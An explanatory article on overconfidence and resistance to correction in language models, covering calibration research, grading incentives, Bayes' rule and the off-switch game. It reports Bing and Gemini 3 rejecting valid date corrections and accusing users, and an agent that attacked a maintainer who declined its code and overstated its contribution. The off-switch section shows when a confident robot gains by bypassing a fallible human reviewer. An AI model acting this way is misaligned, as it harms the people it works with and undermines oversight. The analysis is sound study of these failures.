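# Overconfident self-assessment in language models and their resistance to correction

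## What overconfidence means in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people use one through an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which writes replies to their questions. Some replies are wrong, and a wrong reply can sound as sure as a right one. Researchers call a model overconfident when its confidence is higher on average than its accuracy, a usage borrowed from the psychology of human judgment. Users often also call a model overconfident when it rejects a correction after making a mistake.

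An invented exchange contains both, and one thing more. A user asks an assistant in which year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The model answers 1930. When the user asks how sure it is, it writes 99%. The user objects that the opening was in March 1932 and pastes in a newspaper report of the ceremony. The model replies that the newspaper has the date wrong, and adds that it does not make mistakes about matters of record. (The two halves of the arch met in 1930, so the error is an easy one to make.)

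The 99% is the model's stated confidence, the certainty it expresses in words or as a number. We can tell whether that confidence is too high only by checking many answers, because a model that is right 99 times in 100 when it states 99% confidence will still occasionally give a wrong answer, such as 1930.

In the reply about the newspaper, the model rejects a valid correction. A single case is enough to show this, provided that the answer was wrong and the challenge right. The model's stated confidence doesn't matter here, because a model could write 60% and then refuse to change its answer, or write 99% and abandon it at the first objection.

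The last remark is a general claim to be unable to err. It is a self-report, which is anything a model says about its own knowledge, ability, errors or completed work, and self-reports are poor guides to behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models from six developers to predict their own conduct in nine kinds of test. The correlation between predicted and actual conduct was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted that it would abandon a right answer under pushback 0% of the time in every exam subject, but its measured rate varied by subject. Blandfort and Pawar did not ask about infallibility, so applying their finding to it is an inference, but whether a model says it can err is probably a poor guide to whether it will accept corrections.

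### How a model produces an answer

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a language model produces an answer, using the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which refines the representation of how the tokens relate to one another. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, say "David", adds it to the text and repeats the process, which may yield "Fincher". No separate step checks whether the finished sentence is true. A model may catch an error by writing out its reasoning before it answers, but it produces that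 reasoning by the same process.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, developers show the network enormous quantities of internet text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A network that does this well picks up a great deal of knowledge, since "Paris is the capital of" is easier to continue if one knows the answer. But the network learns to predict what people wrote, whether or not they were right. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, collect people's ratings or comparisons of its replies, and adjust it towards replies that rate well. This shapes the manner of its replies as well as their content. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes part of the impression that a model is a unified person to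 procedures like these, because they encourage reassuring replies in the first person.

### Three signals of confidence

The bridge exchange offers three places to look for the model's confidence, and they need not agree.

Its token probability is the probability that the network assigned to the text "1930". Users normally don't see it. Because it is the probability of a particular wording, it also depends on how many other ways there are to phrase the same answer and on the text before it. To measure the effect of the preceding text, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five openly available models on four sets of questions and compared each answer's token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked the model for a guess and a probability. The models would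 look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set by the first measurement, but overconfident in all 20 by the second. Any claim about a model's token probability therefore has to include the context in which it was measured.

The model writes the stated 99% token by token, like the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the number matches the token probability of the answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for ranges that should contain the right order of magnitude 90% of the time. The ranges it stated did so 63% of the time, while ranges built from its token probabilities did so 85% of the time. The token probabilities therefore held more usable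 information about the model's uncertainty than its stated ranges did.

A model's wording also conveys confidence. "The bridge opened in 1930" and "I believe it was around 1930" contain the same date, but a reader will trust them differently. To use such phrasing as a measure of confidence, researchers first have to convert it into numbers, for instance by having people rate how much certainty each phrase conveys. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) says the main weakness of confidence expressed in words or numbers is that it may reflect a learned style of communication. Some evidence supports this concern. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models favour decisiveness and hedge little. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that, without special instructions,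 most models hedge in ways that match their accuracy poorly.

Researchers also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. If "David Fincher" appears in 95 of 100 replies, they put the model's confidence near 95%. This method needs only the replies, so it is useful when a company does not reveal the token probabilities.

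### Calibration and discrimination

Any confidence signal can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, and the reverse. If a model gets 70% of a set of questions right and writes "70%" beside every answer, it is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. An equally accurate model that writes 99% beside its right answers and 95% beside its wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet a user who knew this pattern could pick out every error. One common score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received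 more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 50%. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence scored about 70% on this measure on average.

Poor calibration matters most where a reader cannot easily check the answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which is about clinical questions, calls wrong medical advice delivered with high certainty "confident failure".

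### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists studied overconfidence for decades before language models existed, but they did not always mean the same thing by it. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorted the research into three kinds.

Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, like a student who believes he got five of ten quiz questions right when he got three. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested models for this by asking them to answer ten questions and estimate how many they had got right. On expert-level physics, Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered about 24% correctly, and its estimates differed from its scores by an average of 65 percentage points. With a score that low, only estimates that were far too high could produce so large a gap.

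Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, then had each model judge pairs of answers, some of which included its own. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but its answer was correct in only 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves. This is a slightly imperfect example of overplacement, because no model said it was better than the others, and a judge can favour its own answer simply by repeating the mistake that produced it.

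Overprecision is too much certainty about what one knows, and researchers usually test for it by asking for a range that should contain the true value. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, people's 90% ranges contained the true value less than half the time. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% ranges for population statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Depending on the model and its settings, the ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

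The three forms of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse. They also noticed a problem with the most common experiment, which asks people how sure they are of each answer separately. Someone who is too sure of a single answer is both overestimating their performance and being overprecise, so the results cannot separate the two. Many tests of language models have the same design, including the bridge exchange with its 99%. These tests can show that a model is overconfident, but not which form its overconfidence takes.

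### What the human words describe

Mahbub and Feng describe DeepSeek-V3 as more "egotistical" than its rivals, using quotation marks, but they counted only choices between answers. They also found that replacing two words of a judge model's own answer with synonyms weakened its preference for that answer, so familiar wording seems to be part of the cause. Their counts would be the same with or without anything like pride behind them, so they don't support calling the model in the exchange arrogant.

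Whether models have beliefs is a harder question than whether they have pride, because "confidence" ordinarily means a state of mind, and Keeling and Street argue that many researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally. They think models plausibly have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have degrees of belief, the usual techniques may fail to measure them, which seems to me the more important doubt when reading experiments. Xu and colleagues give a reason to take this doubt seriously. When they told models to answer as an expert, stated confidence rose, and when they told them to answer as a layman, it fell, while accuracy stayed about the same.

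By contrast, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that attributing beliefs to models can help predict their answers. They asked each model sixteen differently worded questions about every case, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease and whether to order a test. From some of the replies they inferred a single number per case, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining replies. For the most capable models the predictions were good, and stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred number. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the models really have beliefs. Coherence also does not imply accuracy, because a model could be too sure every time even if its bets, diagnoses and stated probabilities agreed perfectly with one another.

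Philosophers disagree about where the burden of proof lies on whether language models have mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing mental states to models as a reasonable default that evidence can overturn, while *Six misconceptions about large language models* warns both against treating a model as a person with stable beliefs and against insisting that it understands nothing. Researchers can study the behaviour without settling this, since "overconfident" can describe a gap between confidence and accuracy, and "refuses" can describe a reply that keeps a wrong answer after a valid correction.

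### When a model should hold its ground

Refusing to change an answer is a fault only if the answer is wrong. If the bridge had really opened in 1930 and the user had misremembered, the model would have been right to hold firm, as a reference source should, though not to boast.

| | Model holds its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer was right** (the challenge is unfounded) | Justified firmness | Caving, which may be sycophancy |
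| **Answer was wrong** (the correction is valid) | Refusal of a valid correction | Repair, if the new answer is right |

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user because the user holds a view, whatever the evidence. It is the opposite of refusing correction, because the model gives the user's objection too much weight rather than too little. Experiments therefore need to measure both the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after a challenge) and the cave rate (the share of right answers that it abandons).

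Either figure alone can mislead. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user objects to all 100 answers. If the model never changes an answer, it still has 80 right, but if it always gives way, it ends with 20 at most. If the user objects only to the 20 errors, a model that never changes an answer still has 80 right, while one that always gives way may reach 100. Training only for a high repair rate could therefore produce a model that agrees with every objection, and training only against caving could produce one that rejects valid corrections.

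The table classifies responses by outcome, but the same outcome can have different causes. Blandfort and Pawar count a right answer abandoned under pushback as sycophancy, but a model might also drop the answer because it was unsure from the start. Conversely, a model may accept the correct date of 1932 only because the user insisted, and would have accepted 1935 just as readily. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to challenge the same model with both true and false objections and see whether it responds differently.

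## Incidents in which deployed systems insisted they were right

The exchange about the Sydney Harbour Bridge is invented, but users have published similar real ones. In February 2023 a Microsoft chatbot told a user that the year was 2022, and in November 2025 a Google model told a researcher that it was 2024. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code. This case is less similar, because the volunteer rejected the code for having been submitted by a machine and had not claimed that it contained an error.

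### Bing and the year 2022

Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot in early February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list. One of them, who posts on Reddit as Curious_Evolver, asked where the new Avatar film was showing. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) reprints much of the conversation. Bing replied that the film had not come out yet and would do so on 16 December 2022. Asked for the current date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. It then wrote that this date "is before December 16, 2022" (Fortune, 2023).

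Up to this point, the chatbot had the right date but had drawn a faulty inference from it. The user pointed out that 2022 cannot be in the future if the year is 2023. Bing agreed and apologised for a mistake, but it resolved the contradiction by withdrawing the correct date and wrote that it had meant 12 February 2022. The user's challenge had led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and it still made the claim that the user was disputing, that the film was not out.

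After that, Bing held its position through the rest of Willison's excerpts. It had already written "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date," and when the user reported that a phone also showed 2023, it suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It said it was very confident, listed the web, the news and the calendar among its sources, and offered to show evidence that the year was 2022. Later it told the user "You have not been a good user" and asked them to admit they were wrong, stop arguing, or start a new conversation with a better attitude. The interface displayed a button that let the user admit to being wrong.

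The user had offered only an assertion and a report of what the phone showed, which is weaker evidence than the newspaper in the bridge example. But the best evidence in the conversation came from Bing, which had itself given the right date a few messages earlier. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* also notes that the chatbot gave the correct date when asked directly. Ignorance of the date therefore can't fully explain what happened.

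The record consists of screenshots, and Silicon Republic warned at the time that such conversations were hard to confirm, although several users and news sites had reported similar replies. Willison thought this one probably wasn't a prank, because it fitted the other examples and the user's posting history looked ordinary. Accounts differ on who asked Bing about the film. 80 Level's *Bing's new AI chatbot shows signs of existential crisis* names Jon Uleis, but in his own post about the screenshots Uleis describes an argument between Bing and somebody else.

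Two explanations circulated. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*, Microsoft blamed very long conversations. Length might account for the increasingly hostile tone, but the original error came in reply to the user's second message. Willison suspected the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation and that users normally don't see. Several people had got the chatbot to reveal effectively the same document, which required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on such instructions instead of the training from human ratings that ChatGPT had received. The document gives this theory limited support. It calls for "defensible" reasoning, but the text he reprints has no line about defending a disputed answer, and it includes a warning that the model's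 internal knowledge stops in 2021.

### Gemini 3 before and after it could search

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had access to Google's Gemini 3 one day before its release on 18 November 2025. Press accounts of his exchange with the model come from his post on X. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes him as writing that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that when he showed it images and search results as evidence, the model dismissed them as fake and accused him of trying to trick it.

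Gemini 3's training data ran only through 2024, and it initially had no internet connection, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. After Karpathy switched on its Google Search tool, the model accepted the date and apologised for its earlier accusations. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock".

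The model refused a valid correction before the error was repaired. Some of its suspicion was defensible, since a user can forge a screenshot and a model without tools cannot look up the original. Its certainty about 2024 is harder to defend, because people always use a model after its training data end, often for years. A model whose data stop in 2024 should therefore expect the year to be later, even before anyone shows it a newspaper.

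The model may have given more weight to its own search results than to the same facts from a user, but one conversation can't establish this. By the time the search tool was on, the conversation already contained a long run of objections, and the search may have returned better evidence than Karpathy had pasted in. A direct test would compare the model's responses to the same news page when the user supplies it and when its own search returns it. The Bing case is a reason not to expect too much of search tools. According to the leaked document, Bing could run up to three searches in a turn, yet it still insisted on the wrong year, though Willison's excerpts don't show whether it ever searched for the date.

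### The agent that attacked a reviewer

Matplotlib is a free, volunteer-maintained library for drawing charts in Python. On 10 February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request, or proposed code change. The account belonged to an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, running on a program called OpenClaw. The pull request replaced one function with a faster equivalent in a few places. Its opening text, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, gave a speed gain of 24% or 36%, depending on the case, and attributed the figures to benchmarks in the project's own description of the task.

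Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request, commenting that the task was for human contributors. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, to limit the burden on its reviewers. The maintainers had also set this task aside to give new programmers practice.

The agent responded with a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It also published a log of its own actions, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). According to the log, the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found a 25% speed improvement that the project had accepted. The agent concluded from this that he was a hypocrite, and it attributed his decision to ego and insecurity. The lessons at the end of the log include "Fight back".

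One complaint in the log, that there had been "No technical review", is accurate. Shambaugh had neither found a bug nor claimed to. The agent was disputing a reviewer's decision and the rule behind it, so the case is not an example of a model denying a mistake after being shown the evidence. A human contributor could have disputed the same rule without being overconfident, but probably not by attacking the reviewer's character.

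In the log, the agent overstated its own work by listing the 36% gain among its results, with the same timings that the pull request had credited to the task description. Shambaugh says he found the improvement and ran those benchmarks himself, so the agent was using his own measurement to accuse him of hypocrisy. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, and that they would not have merged the code anyway. This counts against the agent's description of its contribution as valid, though Shambaugh had also initially thought the change worthwhile.

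A day after the attack, the agent posted an apology. In *WTF*, Mossdorf quotes passages in which it admits that it crossed a line and promises to read project guidelines more carefully and to write about the work rather than the people. In these passages the agent retracts the tone of the attack but does not say whether closing the request was right. The original post stayed online. A human may also have influenced the apology, because the agent's operator later said they had told it to "act more professional" when it reported the negative reactions.

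### The operator and the personality file

That operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the statement. In it, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software with little supervision. When told of a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. However, the statement as Shambaugh reproduces it includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which bears directly on the point in dispute. The sentences on either side are denials, so a "not" has probably dropped out.

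Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence on each side. He plotted the account's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. The agent also produced posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have researched and written them. This is good evidence that software wrote the posts, but much weaker evidence about what the operator had asked for, because the operator could have sent instructions at any time during those hours and nobody has published the private logs.

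Others also doubted whether the agent had acted on its own. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted that it is easy to tell one to do so. Daniel Feenberg, in a reader comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote that nobody can know whether the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

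Part of the prompt is public, if the operator's copy is genuine. OpenClaw agents read a file describing their personality at the start of each session, and this agent's file began by calling it a "scientific programming God". The instructions were to have strong opinions and stop hedging. Another was "Don't stand down", with the advice that if the agent was right, it was right, and shouldn't let humans or other AIs intimidate it. The file also had a rule against being obnoxious, and no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

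The instruction to hold firm applies only when the agent is right, but the agent has to judge that for itself, so an overconfident agent would also follow it when wrong. It is unclear whether the line had this effect here. OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite its own file, and the operator does not know when "Don't stand down" was added, so the agent may have added it. The operator had also been switching between models from several companies, so the post can't be attributed to any one of them.

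### Claims to be unable to err

There are few documented examples of models claiming outright that they cannot err, and none of the published passages from these three cases contains such a claim.

Bing came closest to claiming infallibility. It wrote that it was not wrong about the date, that the user should trust it because it was Bing, and that it had been "right, clear, and polite" throughout. These claims covered only one fact and one conversation. Bing had also apologised for a mistake in that conversation, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in its own infallibility, although the date it took back was in fact correct. Gemini 3 apologised after it had seen the date for itself. In the matplotlib case, the grandest language was an instruction in the agent's personality file to be "good and perfect", not a statement by the agent.

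Even a verified transcript of a model claiming that it cannot err might not show overconfidence. The user could have asked for that sentence, or told the model earlier in the conversation to play a boastful character and cropped that instruction out of the screenshot.

### How often, and why

The Bing and Gemini exchanges, if genuine, show that a widely used chatbot and a leading model have each rejected a plain and valid correction. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because nobody counted the conversations in which it didn't. If a chatbot held ten million conversations a day and insisted on an obvious error in one out of every million, ten users a day would still see this, and one good set of screenshots is enough for a news story. Exchanges in which the model says "you're right, sorry" rarely get published, even when the model was right and should have kept its answer.

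Some errors are also more likely to be reported than others, which probably helps explain why two of these disputes were about the date. Anyone can check the year, so the user knows at once that the model is wrong, and readers find its persistence funny. A model that defended a mistaken drug dose or a misread contract might persuade its user, who would then not report it. Dates are also unusual because a model's training data always end before people use it. Its refusal to accept the correct year may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles corrections in history or medicine.

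Second-hand accounts add errors. In its coverage of the matplotlib incident, the technology news site Ars Technica attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool had generated them.

To find the cause, an investigator needs the full transcript, including any searches the model ran and what they returned, since an earlier message may have asked for the behaviour. The investigator also needs the system prompt, any personality file and the exact version of the model. With these, they can start fresh conversations with the same text and count how often the behaviour returns. Because a model's output is partly random, a single rerun proves little. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 100 reruns, its true rate in that setting is probably below 3%, because at a rate of 3% the chance of not seeing it in 100 reruns would be only about 5%.

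The investigator can then change one thing at a time. For Gemini 3, they could add the current date to the system prompt, or have the user insist on a false year to see whether the model resists just as firmly. Controlled correction tests apply the same method to large sets of questions. For Bing it may be too late. 80 Level reported soon afterwards that the chatbot seemed to have been fixed and knew the year, and rerunning the conversation on an altered system would not explain the original. For MJ Rathbun, the obvious comparison is between runs with and without "Don't stand down". An investigator would need to know which model was running on 11 February and what the file contained that day. Shambaugh asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but he received only a single copy.

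## Theory of why certainty is rewarded and how it blocks correction

The incidents do not show why a model would be so sure of a wrong answer, or why being sure would make it harder to correct. One explanation for the certainty is the way developers grade their models. Two other pieces of theory concern correction. Bayes' rule specifies how much evidence should change someone's confidence, and the off-switch game shows when a machine benefits from letting a person overrule it.

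### Why guessing beats abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student facing a hard exam in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that Kalai and colleagues examined used this grading. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, which favours models that guess.

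Kalai, Nachum and two co-authors, three of the four from OpenAI, published a revised version in Nature (2026), titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

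The theory also explains where wrong answers come from. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout the training text, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model will, after pre-training, produce errors at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

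The proof does not apply to a model after post-training, which can teach it to abstain. In principle, a developer could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not removed more of the guessing because of how models are graded.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right then expects this score from answering:

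p − (1 − p) × L

Answering is worthwhile if the result is above zero, which happens when p/(1 − p) is greater than L. An examiner who wants answers only from a model that is more than t confident should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, and the Nature version has the correct figure.)

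Under ordinary grading, a model that is 60% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers, so it should answer. With a threshold of 75%, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should still answer.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, because the penalty determines how much risk a model should accept. For the Nature version of their paper, they added such instructions to SimpleQA and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although the instructions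 told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident.

They also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. But when they deducted a point for each error, the same replies raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable.

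### What the grading argument leaves out

The argument assumes that a model can usefully estimate its chance of being right and that benchmark scores guide development. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, qualifies the second assumption by saying that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but do not separate them empirically. Training experiments can test the incentive more directly, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models can be trained to follow stated confidence thresholds.

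Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for answering but doesn't explain why it sounds certain when it guesses. "1932, but I'm only 30% sure" earns the same point as "definitely 1932", so the grading gives the model no reason to hide its doubt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme of right, wrong and abstain leaves out hedged answers.

The confident tone could also come from post-training, in which developers often use a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of human raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward model gives higher scores to confidence than to accuracy, the language model will learn to produce detailed fabrications. The strength of this argument depends on how much real reward models favour confidence.

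The argument also doesn't explain why a model would refuse a valid correction. The tests it describes consist of a question and an answer, with no objection afterward. If an examiner objected and then graded the final answer right or wrong, a model would do best to give whichever answer was more probable given the objection. For example, a model that had said the bridge opened in 1930 would gain nothing by defending that date against a newspaper report of the opening in 1932.

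### Replies to Kalai and colleagues

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that incentives are not the main cause. They argue that a language model can only compute the next token, so it does not choose between answering and abstaining. In their view, it has no internal representation of what it knows, and it produces "I don't know" when the context resembles places where that phrase occurred in training. Better grading could therefore make the phrase more common but could not teach the model when to use it.

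The results in Nature count against the last step. With one point deducted per error, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Withholding an answer adds a point if the answer was wrong and loses one if it was right. GPT-5 began with more right answers than wrong ones, so withholding answers at random would have lowered its score. The rise suggests that it withheld mainly wrong answers, so its "I don't know" seems to have some connection with whether the answer would have been wrong. Mentioning the penalty might also have improved the answers themselves, but accuracy barely changed (49% to 50%) when the instruction was simply to make a best guess.

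In their own experiment, Ackermann and Emanuilov used an external program to check the model's claims against a structured body of facts and make it abstain if they failed. They report that this prevented all false answers. This is good evidence that external checking works in areas where somebody has already compiled the facts, but it doesn't show that changes to training cannot help.

Other critics accept that abstaining is useful but dispute how much it would solve. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) treats hallucination as the visible sign of an inaccurate internal picture of the world, which remains incomplete when the model abstains. This seems right, but it is hardly an objection to the scoring proposal, because a model that answers "I don't know" when asked when the bridge opened no longer misleads the user, even though it still lacks the date.

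*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the grading argument alongside a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, but they may be defining hallucination differently. In the proof, it is any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer, which would presumably include "I don't know", whereas Kalai and colleagues count an abstention as a valid reply.

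In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing objects to confidence thresholds on commercial grounds. Xing accepts that they would reduce hallucination but says they would make the product worse to use. If users prefer an assistant that always answers, developers would have a reason to build one even if every benchmark changed its grading.

### How far evidence should move a confident model

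Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence, and it is easiest to apply to odds. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 that the answer is right. Suppose a user then produces evidence that is 20 times more likely to exist if the answer is wrong than if it is right. Bayes' rule divides the odds by 20, which gives 99 to 20, or a confidence of 99/119, about 83%.

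If confidence starts at 99.99%, the evidence lowers the odds from 9,999:1 to 9,999:20, which leaves confidence at about 99.8%. At 100%, the chance of error is zero, so multiplying it by any amount leaves confidence unchanged. More evidence of the same strength lowers confidence further unless it started at 100%, provided each piece is independent of the others.

| Confidence before | After one piece of evidence | After two | After three |
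|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 83% | 20% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High confidence does harm only when it exceeds the model's accuracy. If a model is right on 9,999 of every 10,000 answers it gives with 99.99% confidence, most challenges to those answers are mistaken, and one piece of evidence should barely change its confidence. But if only 80% of those answers are right, a single piece of evidence that is 20 times more likely if the answer is wrong than if it is right should lower the model's confidence to 17%. A model that trusts its original 99.99% estimate will stay at 99.8% and keep the wrong answer.

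Bayes' rule describes how a reasoner should revise a probability, but training does not guarantee that language models follow it. A reasoner who truly held a probability of 100% would never change its answer, but a model's stated "100%" may be only a figure of speech.

A refusal doesn't prove extreme confidence either, because the rule's result also depends on the strength of the evidence. Gemini 3 dismissed Karpathy's images and search results as fakes. If a model assumes that users readily forge such things, it will expect to see them almost as often when it is right about the year as when it is wrong, so even a model that began 80% confident should stay close to 80%. To find out whether initial confidence or distrust of the evidence is responsible, an experimenter could hold the question fixed and vary the quality of the evidence.

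### When an agent gains from human review

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a robot and a human to study who should have the final decision, which Bayes' rule does not determine. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the human would value the result. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

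Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot assigns a 60% probability to +10, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly yields +10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, for an average of 6. Without human review, the robot's best option is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so review adds 6 points. At 99%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9, so review adds only 0.2.

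That small advantage disappears if the human reviewer makes a few mistakes, such as blocking 5% of the good actions while still stopping every bad one.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect reviewer | Defer to a reviewer who blocks 5% of good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With these payoffs, the robot does better by bypassing this reviewer once its confidence exceeds about 97.6%. If the reviewer blocked 20% of good actions, the threshold would fall to about 91%.

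Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. With a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks that the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to prefer acting to deferring if the human is perfectly rational, but it will bypass any human who might make a mistake. For the case in which the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative:

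Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets an action proceed, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's judgment, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human's interventions had nothing to do with the action's value.

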